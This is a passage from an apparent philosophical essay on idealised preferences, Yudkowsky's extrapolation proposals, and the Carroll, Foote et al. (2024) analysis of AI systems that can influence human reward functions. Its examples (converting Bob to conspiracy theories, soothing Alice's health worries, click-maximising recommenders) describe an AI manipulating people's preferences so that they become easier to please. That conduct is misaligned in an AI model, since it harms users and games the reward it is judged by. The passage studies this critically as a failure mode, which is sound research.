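The idealised self may have discovered something precious that Fred can't see, or the process may have turned it into something with no more claim to speak for Fred than a stranger has. Idealising subjectivists need a way to tell which has happened, and they can't do it by checking whether the light machines really are valuable. The same problem arises with much smaller changes. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who hadn't yet read it would regard this effect as brainwashing, but after reading it she would say that she now saw things more clearly.

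One option is to choose the process without consulting Fred's attitudes, for example by requiring only full information. This would correct simple mistakes, such as caring about the happiness of a puppy that is really an unconscious robot. But the order in which Fred learned things might affect what he ended up valuing. And if he values both honesty and kindness for their own sakes, he may know every fact about the world and still not know which to put first when they conflict. The same process could also turn an ant into a vast, fully informed mind, and hardly anyone would rely on that mind to judge what is good for the ant.

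The process could instead be the one Fred himself favours. But Fred may be torn between several ways of reflecting, just as he is torn between honesty and kindness. This approach also leaves no way to correct his opinions about how to reflect. If he favours keeping the beliefs he had at twenty and never hearing another argument, the result will count as his ideal self.

We can't rule out such a process by saying that a more idealised Fred wouldn't favour it, because to know what an idealised Fred would favour, we already need to know how to idealise him. The final self's approval of the process that made it isn't enough either. Someone could brainwash Fred into caring only about paperclips, and he would then be grateful for the brainwashing, since it led him to make more paperclips. This is the same problem as with the vampires' testimony, applied to the choice of a method.

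Idealising may be useful even if no process is uniquely right. Suppose there are a hundred reasonable ways to idealise Fred. Ninety-nine of the resulting selves oppose torturing cats, but the hundred are evenly split over puppies and light machines. Fred then has good guidance about cats but none about the machines. This fits Yudkowsky's original rule that it should be easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to require it.

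Fred could also treat his idealised selves as advisers and decide how far to trust each one. If he learned that one of them was monstrously cruel, he could refuse to follow it, even if the idealisation had been done correctly. The present person would then make the final decision, and the idealised self would no longer set the standard for what is valuable. This approach also offers little help to an AI that has to act for billions of people who would trust different advisers.

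### Approving one step at a time

A more hopeful reply is to idealise Fred in small steps. He can judge a version of himself who has slept well, is in no danger and has had a month to think, even though he can't judge a being the size of a galaxy. If he trusts this improved self, it can choose the next improvement, and so on. Yudkowsky describes a similar procedure. Fred's own judgement has to supply the meaning of "wiser", so an AI can't simply ask what Fred would want if he were wiser. It can ask what he would mean by wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, and then ask that improved Fred for his own definition, while tracking how far each version has moved from the present Fred.

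Asking each version of a person to approve a change beforehand has an advantage over asking the final self whether it is glad, because the change can't have produced the approval. Someone who wanted to turn Fred into a lover of paperclips would need the approval of a Fred who doesn't care about them.

But a series of changes, each approved by the previous version of a person, can lead somewhere the original person would have rejected. If each version of Fred keeps 98 per cent of what the previous version cared about, the loss may seem trivial at every step, yet after a hundred steps only about 13 per cent of the original concerns remain.

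The early steps also matter more than they seem to, because they influence the later ones. Fred may have a reflective side and an affectionate side that often conflict. Giving him more time alone to think may strengthen the reflective side, which then has more influence over the next step. Similarly, if the first round of a group procedure gives educated people extra votes, they will have more say over the rules for the second. The procedure is most convincing while it removes obvious obstacles, such as fear and exhaustion, and less so once the remaining choices are about what to value.

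One remedy would be to let the first Fred veto any step he couldn't follow and accept, which would keep the light machines away from him. But if Americans in 1800 had held such a veto over everything their descendants did, many would presumably have blocked changes that were plainly for the better. Yudkowsky wants extrapolation to allow for such moral growth, so he can't give present people an absolute veto.

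### Changing the person instead of the world

An AI that aims to satisfy people may also find it easier to change what they want than to give them what they want now. Stuart Russell and others pointed this out before Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed it mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They begin with the example of Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse her later requests for junk food. If the assistant has been trained to maximise her future satisfaction, it may do best by soothing her worries about her health, so that she eats badly and is truly satisfied.

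In a standard model of this kind, an AI takes an action *a* in a state *s*, which leads to a new state *s′*. A fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the result. Carroll and colleagues make the score depend on θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ, so two versions of the same person may score the same event differently.

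In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob as he is now gives exposure a score of −100. If it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, he will give further exposure +100. Suppose the AI maximises the total of Bob's scores, each given by Bob as he is at the time, and count leaving him alone as 0. Over *n* steps, constant exposure earns:

−100 + 100(n − 1) = 100(n − 2)

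This is positive from the third step, so any AI that plans at least that far ahead will convert him. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have an objective much like this one.

They also prove a more general result for cases where a person has only two possible cognitive states and can't change back. If the person's long-run average score would be higher after the change than the best average available without it, an AI that looks far enough ahead will make the change. Suppose the visitor scores 6 a year at home. If an AI alters him, he scores −50 in the first year and 9 a year after that in the settlement. Over twenty years, he scores 120 in total if left alone and 121 if altered. An AI planning for twenty years would therefore alter him, though one planning for nineteen would not, and neither would take into account that he doesn't want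 to go.

Making the AI short-sighted isn't a complete solution. Clickbait can raise a reader's score today but leave her disillusioned with everything the site recommends afterwards. An AI that looks only one step ahead will keep serving clickbait, while one that looks further ahead may stop.

Using only the person's original preferences causes other problems. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he likes, it will keep him one, and will convert him again if he stops believing. The original preferences can even lead the AI to change a person. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case of Parfit's about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI that judges by this ambition encourages him until he becomes one. Derek then hates the life, and scores it at −10 for every step that the AI keeps him at it.

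### Eight targets for an AI

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which of a person's changing evaluations an AI should maximise. All of them have serious weaknesses:

| Whose evaluation the AI uses | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| The person at the end | Gives no weight to what earlier selves wanted |
| The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences, or make later selves miserable |
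| The selves the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve beyond that, and can still lead to bad influence |
| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves the natural course of change unaltered | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| The person now, one step ahead | Can still reward harmful influence, as with clickbait |
| A single standard chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can move people away from it |
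| Every self the person could become | May allow only inaction |

They list CEV as an example of a single standard chosen as correct. They don't object to such a standard if it leads to good results, but think one is hard to find for complex situations. Their warning about moving people away from the standard is the fit problem in mathematical form. Suppose an extrapolated Derek favours poetry, and an AI maximises his evaluation. The extrapolated Derek may judge the outcome excellent even though the Derek who has to write the poems finds it miserable. A good adviser would take that misery into account, as Railton's A+ would if he imagined himself in Derek's place. But the mathematics doesn't guarantee this, because it scores the outcome only by the chosen self's evaluations.

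The last rule in the table is one of their own proposals. It allows an AI to act only if every self the person could become would rate the result at least as highly as the result of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the AI then looks for one that no other policy improves on for every self. This protects the visitor. By his present values the altered life scores 2 and staying scores 6, so the AI must leave him alone, even if he would be delighted afterwards. But the rule gives the same veto to selves whom nobody would want to consult. For example, an AI couldn't help a man avoid becoming a compulsive gambler if the gambler he might become would rate the result of that help below the result of doing nothing.

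Bob's case shows why adjusting the mathematics is such a difficult way to improve on these rules. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can fit a story in which the influence seems desirable. If the conspiracy theories were piano lessons, for instance, Bob would dread the first one and love the rest, and most people would be glad that someone had made him start. The scores are the same in both stories, so they can't explain why the lessons seem good for Bob and the conspiracy theories don't.

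Carroll and colleagues suspect that there may be no definitive answer to what an AI should maximise when people's preferences change, but they are cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without one. A parent who insists on piano lessons relies on a view about what makes a child's life go well and on some knowledge of that particular child. An AI with only the child's present and future scores would lack both.
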